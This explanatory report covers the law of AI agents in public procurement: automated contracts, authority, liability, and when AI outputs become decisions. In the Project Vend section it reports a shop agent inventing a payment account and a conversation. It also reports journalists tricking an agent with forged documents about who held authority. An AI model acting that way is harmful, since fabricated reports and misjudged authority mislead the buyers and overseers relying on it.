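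The comparison is less helpful on what to delegate. Congress may give an agency the power to decide, but under *US Telecom* the agency generally needs authority from Congress to pass that power to an outsider. Caputo also suggests that techniques for examining how AI models reach their outputs could reveal more than courts learn about human agencies, but does not test this and calls the analysis preliminary. In the paper's example of setting risk thresholds for AI systems, the AI does much of the technical research and proposes a threshold, but an accountable person might still need to decide whether to accept it.

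## Can an AI agent authorise a purchase or answer for one?

Suppose the hospital gives its AI agent a login to the ordering system, and the agent orders a $90,000 X-ray tube for a scanner that doesn't need one. The supplier ships the tube and sends an invoice. The law treats three questions separately: whether the hospital must pay, which depends on whose act the order was; whether the agent was entitled to place the order, which depends on who can hold authority to buy; and who must answer for the waste if the hospital does pay. The answers sometimes differ for public and private buyers.

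### Contracts that no person has read

A private hospital in the US would probably have to pay. The governing law is usually the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that 49 states have adopted, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. Its rule on automated transactions, enacted by the Massachusetts General Court as *Section 14*, allows the two sides' "electronic agents" to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. An electronic agent is any program that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without reviewing each step, so the term covers simple ordering software as well as AI agents.

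The Act treats the program as a tool, and the intention that a contract normally requires comes from the person who programmed the tool or put it to use. The drafters gave the example of a computer set by its owner to order goods when stock reaches a certain level. The computer's purchase order is the owner's act, just as if an authorised employee had typed it. The drafters had in mind programs that follow preset instructions, but they foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously and left the courts to adapt the definition.

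The Model Law on Automated Contracting of July 2024, from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), is a text that countries can copy into their own legislation. It covers automated systems, expressly including those that do not always produce the same output from the same input. If the buyer and supplier have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose act an automated order is, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the order is attributed to the person who used the system to place orders. In its guide to the law, UNCITRAL (2025) lists factors that help to identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the order. The order is attributed to that person even if it was unexpected or they did not know about it.

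Attribution establishes whose act the order was, but other rules determine its consequences. One optional article of the Model Law would stop a supplier from relying on an order if the buyer could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the buyer did not expect it. If a hospital with four scanners ordered one X-ray tube, the order would look normal to the supplier, but an order for 400 would not. Countries that leave this article out still have their ordinary law of mistake.

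A small Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), applied similar reasoning to information given by a chatbot. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for a flight. It suggested that passengers could claim the reduced bereavement fare after booking, but airline employees later told Moffatt that they could not. The dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. The airline's defence implied that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or from a chatbot. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus fees and interest, according to Daily Hive's *Air Canada ordered to pay customer after airline's chatbot misguided him*. The case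 illustrates attribution well, but it is a weak precedent because the chatbot only gave information and did not make a contract, and because the tribunal's decisions do not bind courts.

### Why a US agency is harder to bind

A company can owe money on a purchase that its own rules did not allow. If it has given a supplier good reason to believe that an employee may buy on its behalf, that employee can usually bind it to a purchase even when exceeding an internal limit. Lawyers call this apparent authority. By contrast, only an official with actual authority, granted by a statute, a regulation or a superior, can bind the US government.

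The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Crop Ins. Corp v. Merrill* (1947). Wheat growers in Idaho applied for insurance from a government corporation and told its local committee that they were replanting 400 of their 460 acres after an earlier sowing of winter wheat. The committee assured them that the whole crop was insurable, but a published regulation excluded replanted wheat of this kind. When drought destroyed most of the crop, the corporation refused to pay for the replanted acres.

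The Court sided with the corporation by five votes to four. It accepted that the growers had reasonably believed what they heard, and it assumed that a private insurer would have had to pay. But it held that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that an official has exceeded his authority, even if the official doesn't know the limits of that authority. Justice Jackson, dissenting, thought it absurd to expect farmers to read the Federal Register, and saw no reason why only citizens should have to be so careful.

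The rule still governs agreements with federal agencies. *Authority to Settle*, US government guidance on resolving disputes, warns that people who deal with an agency must make sure its representative has actual authority. A supplier that has already delivered may recover some payment. In a dispute over equipment that the Forest Service had used, GAO cited *Merrill* and reasoned that the government should be liable only for the benefits it had received. Under the codified Federal Acquisition Regulation, a suitably senior official can also ratify (approve afterwards) an unauthorised commitment. The conditions include a benefit to the government, a fair and reasonable price, and a contract that would otherwise have been proper.

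Under the present US rules, software cannot hold the authority that *Merrill* requires, though a legislature could change this. The regulation defines a contracting officer as a person, and whoever appoints one must consider the candidate's experience, training, judgment and character. The rules on contractors also allow only government employees to award contracts. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of US case law, says that under the general law of agency, computer programs are instruments of the people who use them and cannot be legal agents.

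An AI agent's order can still bind a federal agency if the law treats it as the act of an official who has authority. A 2000 federal statute on electronic signatures accepts contracts formed by electronic agents if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. If a contracting officer reads the agent's draft order for the X-ray tube and sends it, the order is plainly the officer's. If the officer has told the agent to order a tube whenever a scanner's own diagnostics report a failure, there is a good argument that the resulting order is also the officer's. The argument fails if the order exceeds the officer's written authority, and it is weak if the agent has departed from its instructions. In those cases the supplier may be in the same position as the Idaho farmers, with an official-looking order that no official had authorised.

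### Albania's virtual minister

Albania made the best-known attempt to give software a public office. *AI in public Procurement* (Brojka, 2026) recounts that the government had already put most public services online and used AI to help align its laws with those of the EU. Its online portal had offered a virtual assistant called Diella since January 2025. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a virtual minister responsible for public procurement, saying it would make tenders entirely free of corruption.

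Diella's title suggested more legal power than it gave. Akin's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister*, published by the law firm, says that the constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens over 18 and that observers regard the appointment as symbolic. The president's decrees on the new cabinet made the Prime Minister directly responsible for the virtual ministry, according to the Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister*. Rama said that the government was delegating only the rapid processing of data to Diella, not final decisions, according to Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*, a Romanian summary of reporting by the Spanish newspaper El País.

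The most specific description of the system's work comes from DESIblitz, a lifestyle and news site, so it deserves some caution. The plan was for Diella to help officials draft terms of reference, set eligibility criteria, fix price ceilings and verify bidders' documents, with a human expert signing off its recommendations at every stage. On this description, the "minister" does the work of a contract specialist.

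The project's later problems had little to do with the software's abilities. Prosecutors placed the director of the state agency that built Diella, and her deputy, under house arrest in a corruption case. The allegations include rigging public tenders, and kidnapping and intimidating a technology entrepreneur to make him withdraw from one. Separately, the actor whose face and voice the avatar uses sued the government, claiming that she had never consented to this use (Shehu, 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*).

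In November 2026 the government presented a new centralised purchasing system in which a specialised operator buys for the ministries. Rama again said that technology would support every step and that decisions would remain human, according to the government Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. A video message in Diella's voice described Diella's task as to "contribute" to transforming procurement. The message, which appears in 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, gives figures for Diella's work on the citizens' portal, including more than three million interactions and 160,000 documents, but none for tenders.

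### Orders within a rule that a person has set

Albania's officials sign at each stage, but many organisations already buy routine goods without a person approving each order. Suppose the hospital's stores manager wants the software to reorder the disposable syringes that the scanning department uses. "Restock automatically, within a price cap" could describe two very different arrangements.

| Choice | Fixed reorder rule | AI agent with only a price cap |
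|---|---|---|
| When to order | When 200 boxes remain | When the agent predicts a shortage |
| What to order | One listed syringe | Any syringe the agent considers equivalent |
| Quantity | 500 boxes | The agent's estimate of need |
| Supplier | The holder of an existing contract | Any seller below the cap |
| Price | The contract price, up to the cap | Any price up to the cap |

Under the fixed rule, people have made every purchasing decision in advance and the software only counts boxes, so it would be artificial to say that the software decides to buy. Under the second arrangement, a person has decided only how much the hospital may pay for a box. The agent selects the supplier and judges whether a different syringe will fit the hospital's equipment. A public buyer would normally leave both choices to an official.

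Procurement law has long accepted orders that follow from an earlier decision. Under Article 33 of the EU's Directive 2014/24, a buyer can set up a framework agreement with several suppliers and then place orders without a new competition, provided the agreement contains all the terms and the objective conditions for choosing a supplier for each order. Software that applies those conditions adds no new judgment. US agencies can buy without seeking competing quotes below the "micro-purchase" threshold, normally $15,000 since October 2025, but an authorised person must still consider the price reasonable. A well-researched price cap might record that judgment in advance for a standard syringe, but it would be less convincing for an X-ray tube, whose fair price depends on the model, the warranty and how soon the hospital needs it.

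Capping each order also leaves total spending unlimited. An agent with a limit of $10,000 per order could spend $100,000 in ten orders, and US rules forbid buyers from splitting a purchase to stay below a threshold. The person who sets the agent's purchasing rule therefore needs authority for everything the agent could spend under it. They must also revisit the rule, because a price that was fair in January may be far too high by June.

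*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's authority, which is the set of decisions it is permitted to make, from its autonomy, which is how independently it makes them in practice. The paper lists restocking among the tasks that companies delegate to agents, with people setting the limits in advance and supervising. It also notes that companies are going further, and that the firm Pactum AI automates many of Walmart's negotiations with suppliers.

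Trumpler and colleagues tested how much autonomy helps agents in a simulated beer distribution game, a standard exercise in which each stage of a supply chain orders from the one above it. The link between an agent's autonomy and its costs was weak. Greater autonomy helped the stages nearer the factory and harmed those nearer the customer. A simulated game is weak evidence about a particular hospital's purchasing, but the result doesn't support the idea that an agent generally buys better with more autonomy.

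### A shop run by an AI agent

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, tried the more open arrangement with real goods in Project Vend, an experiment with the evaluation company Andon Labs. In spring 2025, a version of Claude managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, searched for suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers by text message. Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler and restocked the shelves.

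The agent was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, but the shop lost money. It started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800, partly because the agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. The agent also told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee.

In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase, which used newer models, better tools and a second AI agent acting as chief executive. Loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to procedure, such as requiring the agent to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. The supervising agent helped less, because it approved far more requests for lenient treatment than it refused. Both agents were also ready to fix a price for a large delivery of onions months in advance,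 until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US statute bans trading in onion futures.

The Wall Street Journal hosted a similar shop in its newsroom that winter, and its journalists tried to mislead the agent. It ordered a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, gave away much of its stock and ended more than $1,000 in debt. One journalist produced forged company documents to show that the supervising agent had lost its powers, and the shop's agent accepted them. These were small trials with models from 2025, and few hospital suppliers would try so hard to trick a buyer, so the losses are a poor guide to how a current agent would perform. The forged documents matter more for the question of authority, because an agent that can be wrong about who is in charge is a poor judge of whether it has permission to spend.

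### From a wrong fact to a signature

An agent can cause a bad purchase without placing the order itself. Suppose the agent is gathering evidence for the emergency scanner contract and reads an email in which a maintenance company declines to service one old model. The agent writes in its market summary that the company cannot service the hospital's scanners. A contract specialist copies the sentence into the justification for a direct award, a technical employee certifies the data, and the contracting officer certifies the whole document and signs a contract with a more expensive supplier. None of them opens the original email. When reviewers miss an error like this, several people and organisations may have to answer for it, in different ways.

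The public body is answerable to outsiders for the purchase. The excluded company can protest the agency's decision, and a court can send that decision back, as the Court of Federal Claims did with the tax agency's scanning contract. Blaming the software would not help the agency. The UNCITRAL Model Law states the general principle that using an automated system does not by itself excuse a party from the consequences of breaking a legal rule.

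Inside the hospital, the contracting officer answers for the signature. The officer certified the justification to the best of their knowledge and belief, so an honest mistake does not make the certificate a lie. The mistake may still lead to a reprimand or the loss of authority to sign contracts, especially if the email was attached and would have taken a minute to read. The technical employee has to explain why they certified unchecked data. Neither would ordinarily have to repay the extra cost.

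The certifying officer, who approves the payment, faces greater personal liability. Under 31 USC 3528, the officer is responsible for the information in the payment voucher and its supporting records, for the arithmetic, and for the legality of the payment. The officer must repay the government if a payment is improper because the certificate was inaccurate or misleading, if the law prohibits the payment, or if it does not represent a legal obligation under the funds used. The statute does not require proof that the officer was careless.

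The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, may relieve the officer on either of two grounds. The first is that the officer relied on official records, did not know the true facts, and could not have discovered them with reasonable diligence and inquiry. The second is that the government incurred the obligation in good faith, no law specifically prohibited the payment, and the government received value for it.

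The difference between these grounds matters when an agent makes a mistake. If the hospital paid too much for real repairs under the emergency contract, the certifying officer could probably rely on the second ground. But if the agent compares the supplier's invoice with the service log and reports 14 repairs when the log shows 11, the hospital received nothing for the other three. The officer then needs the first ground and must show that reasonable checking would not have revealed the error, which would be difficult if the log was easy to open. GAO has long accepted that officers who handle large numbers of automated payments cannot check each one and may rely on the system, provided that regular reviews show that it works properly. An agency that wanted the same treatment for an AI agent would presumably need comparable reviews of the agent.

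At the Defense Department, liability can extend beyond certifying officers to the employees who supply them with information. Under 10 USC 2773a, the department can designate these employees as accountable officials and charge them for improper payments that result from their negligence. If an AI agent takes over an employee's job of supplying the figures, it cannot be an accountable official, so the department would have to name someone else to be accountable for the figures.

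The software's supplier is liable to the hospital mainly under their contract. Business software terms commonly disclaim responsibility for the accuracy of the output and cap what the supplier will pay, so the hospital may recover little. The Model Law leaves such claims to other law. The EU's new product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, but it compensates individuals for harm such as injury or damaged property, so it would not cover a public body's overpayment.

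A buyer has a better chance of recovering money from a consultant, as the Australian government found in 2025. Deloitte Australia had charged the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations about A$440,000 to review the system that applies penalties to jobseekers. After the department published the report, Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In a corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used an OpenAI language model, but it did not say that the model had caused the errors. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, and the department said that the report's recommendations had not changed.

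The department could ask for money back because it had bought the report from a firm that was responsible for the contents. If one of the department's own employees had produced the same report with the same model, there would have been no fee to refund, and the software's supplier could have cited its terms to deny responsibility. The refund covered only part of the price and did not compensate anyone who had relied on the report. It came about because an outsider checked the references.

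### Does AI leave a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers argue that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is rightly responsible. Andreas Matthias gave the best-known version of this argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that people are responsible for an outcome only if they could foresee it and had some control over what produced it. The maker and user of a learning machine cannot fully predict or control what it does, and the machine cannot itself bear responsibility, leaving a gap in responsibility for the harm. In the scanner case, the supplier never told the agent to misread the email, the contract specialist didn't know it had done so, and the agent has nothing a penalty could take away.

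AI agents make the problem harder because so many parties contribute to what they do. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, notes that different people may design, own and operate the parts of an agent, and that the way the parts combine can change with each request. A decision may then not be traceable to any particular person. He proposes setting out sufficiently detailed promises about what each part will do, then looking for the promise that failed. The agent's owner remains ultimately responsible. The paper's approach is theoretical and the paper does not test it on a real dispute, but commercial lawyers already do something similar.

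Two such lawyers, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), are drafting standard terms for companies that contract through automated systems, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, which the European Law Institute has yet to approve. Such terms let a buyer and a supplier agree before the first order how they will treat an automated mistake. One can reply to Matthias that responsibility in this sense doesn't depend on predicting the particular error. Employers pay for employees' mistakes that no employer could have foreseen, and the certifying officer becomes liable when the payment is made, whoever made the mistake. The hospital could likewise decide in advance that a named specialist answers for the market summary, the stores manager for the reorder rule, and the software's supplier for keeping a usable log.

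This reply is convincing for money and for the duty to put things right, but less so for blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studied accidents in automated systems, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a failure over which they had little control. A specialist who must answer for 300 pages of agent-written summary by Friday could easily become one. Assigning the duty is fair only if the specialist also has the time, the source documents and the power to refuse. The rules on certifying officers reflect this by allowing relief for an official who could not have discovered the truth. But when an officer gets relief and nobody else can be made to repay, the public bears the loss. That part of the gap is real, though the same gap exists when a human clerk makes an undetectable mistake.

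Assigning responsibility to someone in advance also cannot establish criminal intent, which corruption offences generally require. Albania's opposition asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or facilitated a fraud, and sarcastically suggested the programmer. If somebody manipulated the system to favour a bidder, prosecutors could charge that person, just as they could charge an official who altered the scores by hand. If the system only misread a document, the contract might be void, money might have to be repaid and someone might be dismissed, but there would probably be no crime.

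## When does preparing the evidence become making the decision?

In the emergency purchase, one wrong sentence from the hospital's AI agent excluded a maintenance company from consideration. No official had decided to exclude it, but the decision was formally the contracting officer's.

US, EU, UK and Italian rules all address when an output like that sentence counts as a decision, or comes close enough to one to need safeguards. Some depend on how much weight the output carried, others on what the official did with it. An invented bid illustrates the differences.

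### One bid and seven outputs

Suppose the hospital runs a separate competition for maintaining its oldest scanner. In the solicitation, it asks for an engineer on site within four hours, seven days a week, and gives response time more weight than price. One of the eight bids comes from Anna Keller, a self-employed engineer. In her main text, she promises to attend within four hours on working days. In an annex, she adds that a partner firm covers weekends on the same terms. The agent misses the annex. Depending on its instructions, it could give the evaluation board any of the following.

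| Output | What the board receives about Keller |
|---|---|
| Extracted text | Her sentence promising four hours on working days, with the page number |
| Summary | Four-hour response on weekdays, second-lowest price |
| Flagged gap | No weekend response time found |
| Draft weakness | Lack of weekend cover risks long breakdowns: a significant weakness |
| Score | 41 out of 100 for response time |
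| Ranking | Seventh of eight |
| Pre-filled award decision | A document awarding the contract to a rival, Harlow Medical, with reasons and a space for the signature |

The extracted sentence is accurate, and so is what the summary includes. The later outputs all repeat the omission of the annex, and each leaves the officials less to work out for themselves.

### How a file steers the person who signs it

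The agent's choice of documents affects the result. If it reads only the main proposals because the annexes run to hundreds of pages, Keller loses her weekend cover before anyone has judged the bids. A search of past contracts that goes back only two years may miss one that went badly the year before that.

A board with one afternoon for eight bids may study the first three on the list and skim the rest, so Keller could lose just because it is listed seventh. *Meaningful human involvement*, a report by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, offers some evidence for this from recruitment. Most employers told the regulator that their scoring software only supported decisions, because a manager reviewed the scores. But the regulator frequently saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring applicants. In the report's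 case study, a manager reads the applications marked green and perhaps some of the amber ones, but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator counts the red rejections as automated decisions, even though the manager makes the final click. The report doesn't measure how often this happens, and a hiring manager may face far more applications than a board faces bids.

Omissions are harder to catch than a bad ranking. A board member who disagrees with a seventh-place ranking can look into it, but nothing in the phrase "four-hour response on weekdays" suggests that an annex exists.

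A score combines several judgments in one number. Keller's score of 41 depends on how heavily the agent counted weekends against weekdays, and the solicitation may not have set that weighting. In a note on Mondaq for local governments in Western Australia, the law firm K&L Gates lists assessment against unstated criteria as a risk of using AI on tenders. A board that adopts the score could therefore unknowingly break the rule that it must judge bids solely on the published factors.

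Drafting the conclusion first changes the official's task from finding reasons to choose Harlow Medical to finding a reason to overturn a finished decision. People also do this without software. Several days before the acquisition plan gave a justification, an employee at the US tax agency wrote that the agency would keep Iron Mountain. Software makes finished drafts much easier to produce, and experiments on automation bias have tested how readily people accept them.

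None of this makes the agent's work improper in itself. US rules already let contractors do technical evaluations of bids, which can include much of what the agent does for Keller's bid. The legal tests therefore have to distinguish acceptable help from help that amounts to making the decision.

### "A principal basis" in the United States

The US test is in memorandum M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which has governed federal agencies' own use of AI since 3 April 2025. It places extra duties on "high-impact" AI. A use of AI is high-impact if the output is "a principal basis for decisions or actions" and those decisions or actions have a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on one of six groups of interests:

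- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources

For the first three groups the memorandum refers to an "individual or entity", so it can protect companies as well as people.

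Two details make the test broad. The word "a" allows more than one principal basis, so the agent's ranking could qualify alongside the board's own reading. A use can also be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so adding a reviewer does not by itself take the ranking outside the test. However, the memorandum does not treat software that only follows human-defined rules as AI, so the test would not cover a program that rejects any bid over 50 pages.

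If a use is high-impact, the agency must test the system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. Someone at the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named individual must sign to accept the risk. People affected must have access to human review and, where appropriate, an appeal. Agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to document these practices, and must stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply. The agency's chief AI officer can exempt small, short pilots by certifying them, and can also waive individual requirements.

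Lawyers can disagree about whether using AI to evaluate bids is high-impact. Timm, a lawyer who litigates bid protests for contractors, says in *Disclosure for thee but not for me* that there is "no doubt" that it is. He argues that generative AI may help to disqualify a bid, rank proposals or assign weaknesses, and so directly affects who wins. In civilian agencies' 2026 inventories of AI uses, he counted more than 50 uses of language-based AI for procurement or administrative functions. Agencies had labelled one of them high-impact. The others included a health department tool for "co-drafting technical evaluation documents", which could cover a draft weakness like Keller's.

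The argument moves quickly from saying that a tool helps with a decision to saying that it is a principal basis for it. A tool that checks page references also helps a board, but few people would call it a basis for the award. Timm also points to effects on contractors and government spending, but neither is among the six interests in the definition. An agency could argue that selling to the government is different from seeking access to its programmes or services. A contractor could answer that "other programs" is a broad phrase and that the memorandum expressly covers entities. Scanner maintenance offers a better argument, because a poor choice of engineer could affect patients' health and safety.

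The memorandum lists 15 kinds of use it presumes are high-impact, and bid evaluation is not among them. An official who decides that a listed use is not high-impact must notify the chief AI officer in writing. The memorandum imposes no such duty for unlisted uses, so an agency can decide not to label a bid-scoring tool high-impact without recording why. One listed use is translation that directly informs an agency decision. If Keller had written her bid in German and the board had relied on a machine translation, the agency might have had a stronger reason to apply the label to the translation than to the ranking. Agencies keep discretion over the final label, according to the law firm Wiley's *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* (2025).

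Timm also describes the Defense Department as exempt from these requirements, but the memorandum's main text exempts the department by name from only the annual inventory. It separately excludes AI in national security systems.

### When a score is already a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Profiling means automatically evaluating someone using their personal data. A buyer may not be able to avoid this rule by arguing that an official makes the final choice. The EU's Court of Justice rejected a similar argument about bank loans in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling.

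SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman credit, she asked SCHUFA for the information behind her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weighting as a trade secret. It said the lenders made the actual decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

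The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that if scoring were only a preparatory act, the applicant would have nobody to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA would have no duty to give one and the lender generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

A bidding company can seldom use this ruling, because the GDPR protects the personal data of human beings. If Keller ran her business as a limited company, the agent's score would normally concern the company. The bid might still contain engineers' CVs, but losing the contract would mainly affect their employer. Keller has a better case as a self-employed engineer, though she would have to show that the score evaluated her personally and that losing the contract affected her as seriously as being refused a loan. If she succeeded, the hospital would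 need one of the regulation's exceptions: explicit consent, authorisation by law, or necessity for entering into a contract. Necessity would be hard to prove, since a board can compare eight bids without a score.

The ruling's reach is also open to argument. As a commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, the Court relied on the referring court's description of how lenders used the scores. It did not have to say what share of refusals would be enough. The Court also stressed that three parties were involved. A hospital that buys scores from a software company is in much the same position as the banks. But if the hospital runs the agent itself, it can give Keller the explanation, and the Court's worry about a gap in protection applies less strongly.

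### "Meaningful human involvement" in the United Kingdom

Section 80 of the UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025), fully in force since 5 February 2026, amended the UK GDPR so that a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. As in the EU, the rule protects individuals and covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

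The Act doesn't define "meaningful", though ministers can make regulations about it. The ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), partly explains the term. The reviewer should assess the decision while it can still be changed, be able to influence the outcome, and have the authority to alter it. The reviewer should also understand the system's logic and limits and take the relevant data into account. Occasional spot checks are not enough, since the unchecked decisions have no reviewer. People who only designed the system don't count as reviewers.

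On this reading, a board member who opens Keller's bid and weighs it has been meaningfully involved, but one who only confirms her seventh place from the ranking screen has not. Within the same competition, using the same software, the decision about one bidder can therefore be automated while the decision about another is human.

The guidance also says that a system does not make a separate decision when it applies a simple rule set by a person, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. Consultation on the guidance closed on 29 May 2026. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) says that the guidance was still a draft in August and that courts will have to take the later statutory code into account.

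The EU prohibits automated decisions using ordinary personal data, subject to exceptions, while the UK now generally allows them with safeguards. The hospital would have to tell Keller about the automated decision and let her comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. A "reject" button that nobody uses might satisfy that wording, but it would not count as meaningful involvement under the ICO's draft.

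### Italy's rules for procurement itself

Article 30 of Italy's public contracts code (Legislative Decree 36/2023) encourages public buyers to automate their work where possible, including with AI, and sets conditions for decisions taken through automation. Every bidder, including a company, has a right to know that an automated process concerns it and to receive meaningful information about the logic. The process must include a human contribution capable of checking, validating or refuting the automated decision, and the buyer must take steps to prevent discrimination. These conditions follow principles that Italy's highest administrative court developed in 2019, in cases about an algorithm that assigned teachers to schools.

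Article 14 of the Italian Parliament's *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (2025), in force since 10 October 2025, allows AI to serve and support decisions throughout public administration. Its use must respect the power to decide of the person, who alone remains responsible. *In G.U. la nuova legge italiana sull'intelligenza artificiale*, a summary by the local bar association Ordine Avvocati Sondrio, also describes AI's role as always one of support.

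The two articles are not fully consistent. Article 30 allows an automated decision that a person can then refute, while Article 14 requires a person to decide. One way to reconcile them is to let fixed-rule software reject a late bid, subject to human control, but let an AI agent only propose a rejection. A cautious Italian hospital would follow Article 14, the stricter of the two, whenever it used AI.

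### What EU procurement and AI law leave out

The EU has no general equivalent of Article 30. Directive 2014/24 requires equal treatment and transparency however a buyer prepares its evaluation, but has no provision on AI. It does allow electronic auctions, in which software automatically re-ranks bids using a formula the buyer has disclosed, after a full initial evaluation. The European Commission has planned to revise the procurement directives, but a proposal cannot change buyers' duties until the Parliament and Council adopt it.

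The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, does not include bid evaluation in Annex III, its list of high-risk uses. The list includes recruitment, public benefits and the creditworthiness of individuals, so a tender to hire particular people might come close. Even a listed system can be exempt from the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a preparatory task for an assessment. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people. EU legislators thus made preparatory work a possible ground for exemption, whereas the Court in SCHUFA refused to treat a score that settled the outcome as mere preparation.

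### Applying the tests to Keller's bid

In the table, we assume that Keller makes the same bid to a hospital in each legal system. For the US entries, we also assume that losing the contract affects one of the six protected interests, and for the EU and UK entries, that it affects her significantly enough.

| Output | US: a principal basis? | EU: a decision in itself? | UK: solely automated? | Italy: lawful support? |
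|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted text | Rarely | No, it doesn't evaluate her | No | Yes |
| Summary | If the board reads little else | Probably not, unless it evaluates her and settles the result | If it leads to rejection with no real review | Yes, if officials can check it |
| Flagged gap | If it is a main reason for excluding her | If such flags nearly always lead to exclusion | If nobody checks the bid before excluding her | Yes, if an official can refute it |
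| Draft weakness | If the board adopts it as a main reason | If the board nearly always follows such drafts | If the board adopts it without weighing the bid | Yes, if the board makes its own judgment |
| Score | If it largely determines the shortlist | If a low score nearly always means rejection | If officials pass over low scores | Yes, if officials can overturn it |
| Ranking | If the board largely follows it | If a low place nearly always means rejection | If officials study only the top bids | Yes, if officials can overturn it |
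| Pre-filled award decision | Yes, if the official adopts it | Yes, if signing is a formality | Yes, if signing is a formality | Only as a draft for the official's own decision |

The tests disagree most about a ranking that officials review carefully and then follow, and mostly agree about the cases at either end of the table. Suppose the board reads all eight bids, finds Keller's annex and moves her up to third, but otherwise keeps the agent's order. Under the UK test the decisions are human, because the board reviewed every bid and changed one result. In the US the ranking could still be a principal basis for the decision, because human oversight doesn't rule that out. Italy would allow the process, but if it amounted to an automated decision, bidders would have a right to know about the automation.

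The EU answer is the least certain. If the board kept the agent's order in 95 of 100 competitions, a losing bidder could say that the board draws strongly on the ranking. The hospital could reply that the ranking was usually right and that the board would have reached the same order alone. The rate of agreement is consistent with both explanations, and the Court did not have to distinguish between them in SCHUFA.

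The tests also differ in whom they help. If Harlow Medical, a company, had come seventh because of a missed annex, Article 30 would help it, but neither data protection law normally would. The US memorandum could also apply, but it has no provision for cancelling an award when an agency ignores the memorandum. Harlow would more likely protest that the evaluation was unreasonable or that the officials had not used their own judgment. AI reports from a bid evaluation came before a US court in the *TRAX* case.

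### If every summary influences the reader

A sceptic can object that all these tests depend on a distinction between preparing and deciding that doesn't exist. Every summary leaves something out and every list has an order. A contract specialist's memo has always shaped what the contracting officer thinks. If influencing a decision counts as making it, officials have never made their own decisions, and if it doesn't, the agent's ranking is no more troubling than the memo.

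The sceptic is right that no output is neutral. Even the extracted sentence influences the board, because the agent picked it out of a long bid. But the legal tests don't depend on influence alone. The US and EU tests depend on how much weight the output carried, and the UK test depends on whether a person really took part. These are matters of degree, like "serious injury" in the urgency exception. Officials have to apply that term even though nobody can say exactly when an injury becomes serious.

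In the Social Security Administration case, GAO accepted a contract specialist's work because the contracting officer had directed and supervised it, not simply because all memos have influence. An agency that wants the same treatment for an agent's memo needs to show that the contracting officer directed and supervised the agent's work in a comparable way.

One way to judge how much an output influenced a decision is to imagine a different output for the same bid. If the board would have accepted second place for Keller as readily as seventh, the ranking settled her position. If the board would have opened her bid and corrected either mistake, the ranking was preparation, even if the board ended up agreeing with it. Nobody can be certain how a past decision would have changed, but officials' notes and the system's logs can give some indication. K&L Gates advises councils to keep records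 showing that AI outputs "informed, but did not determine, the outcome". A statement to that effect proves little by itself, but a note that the board had compared Keller's annex with the draft weakness would be much better evidence.

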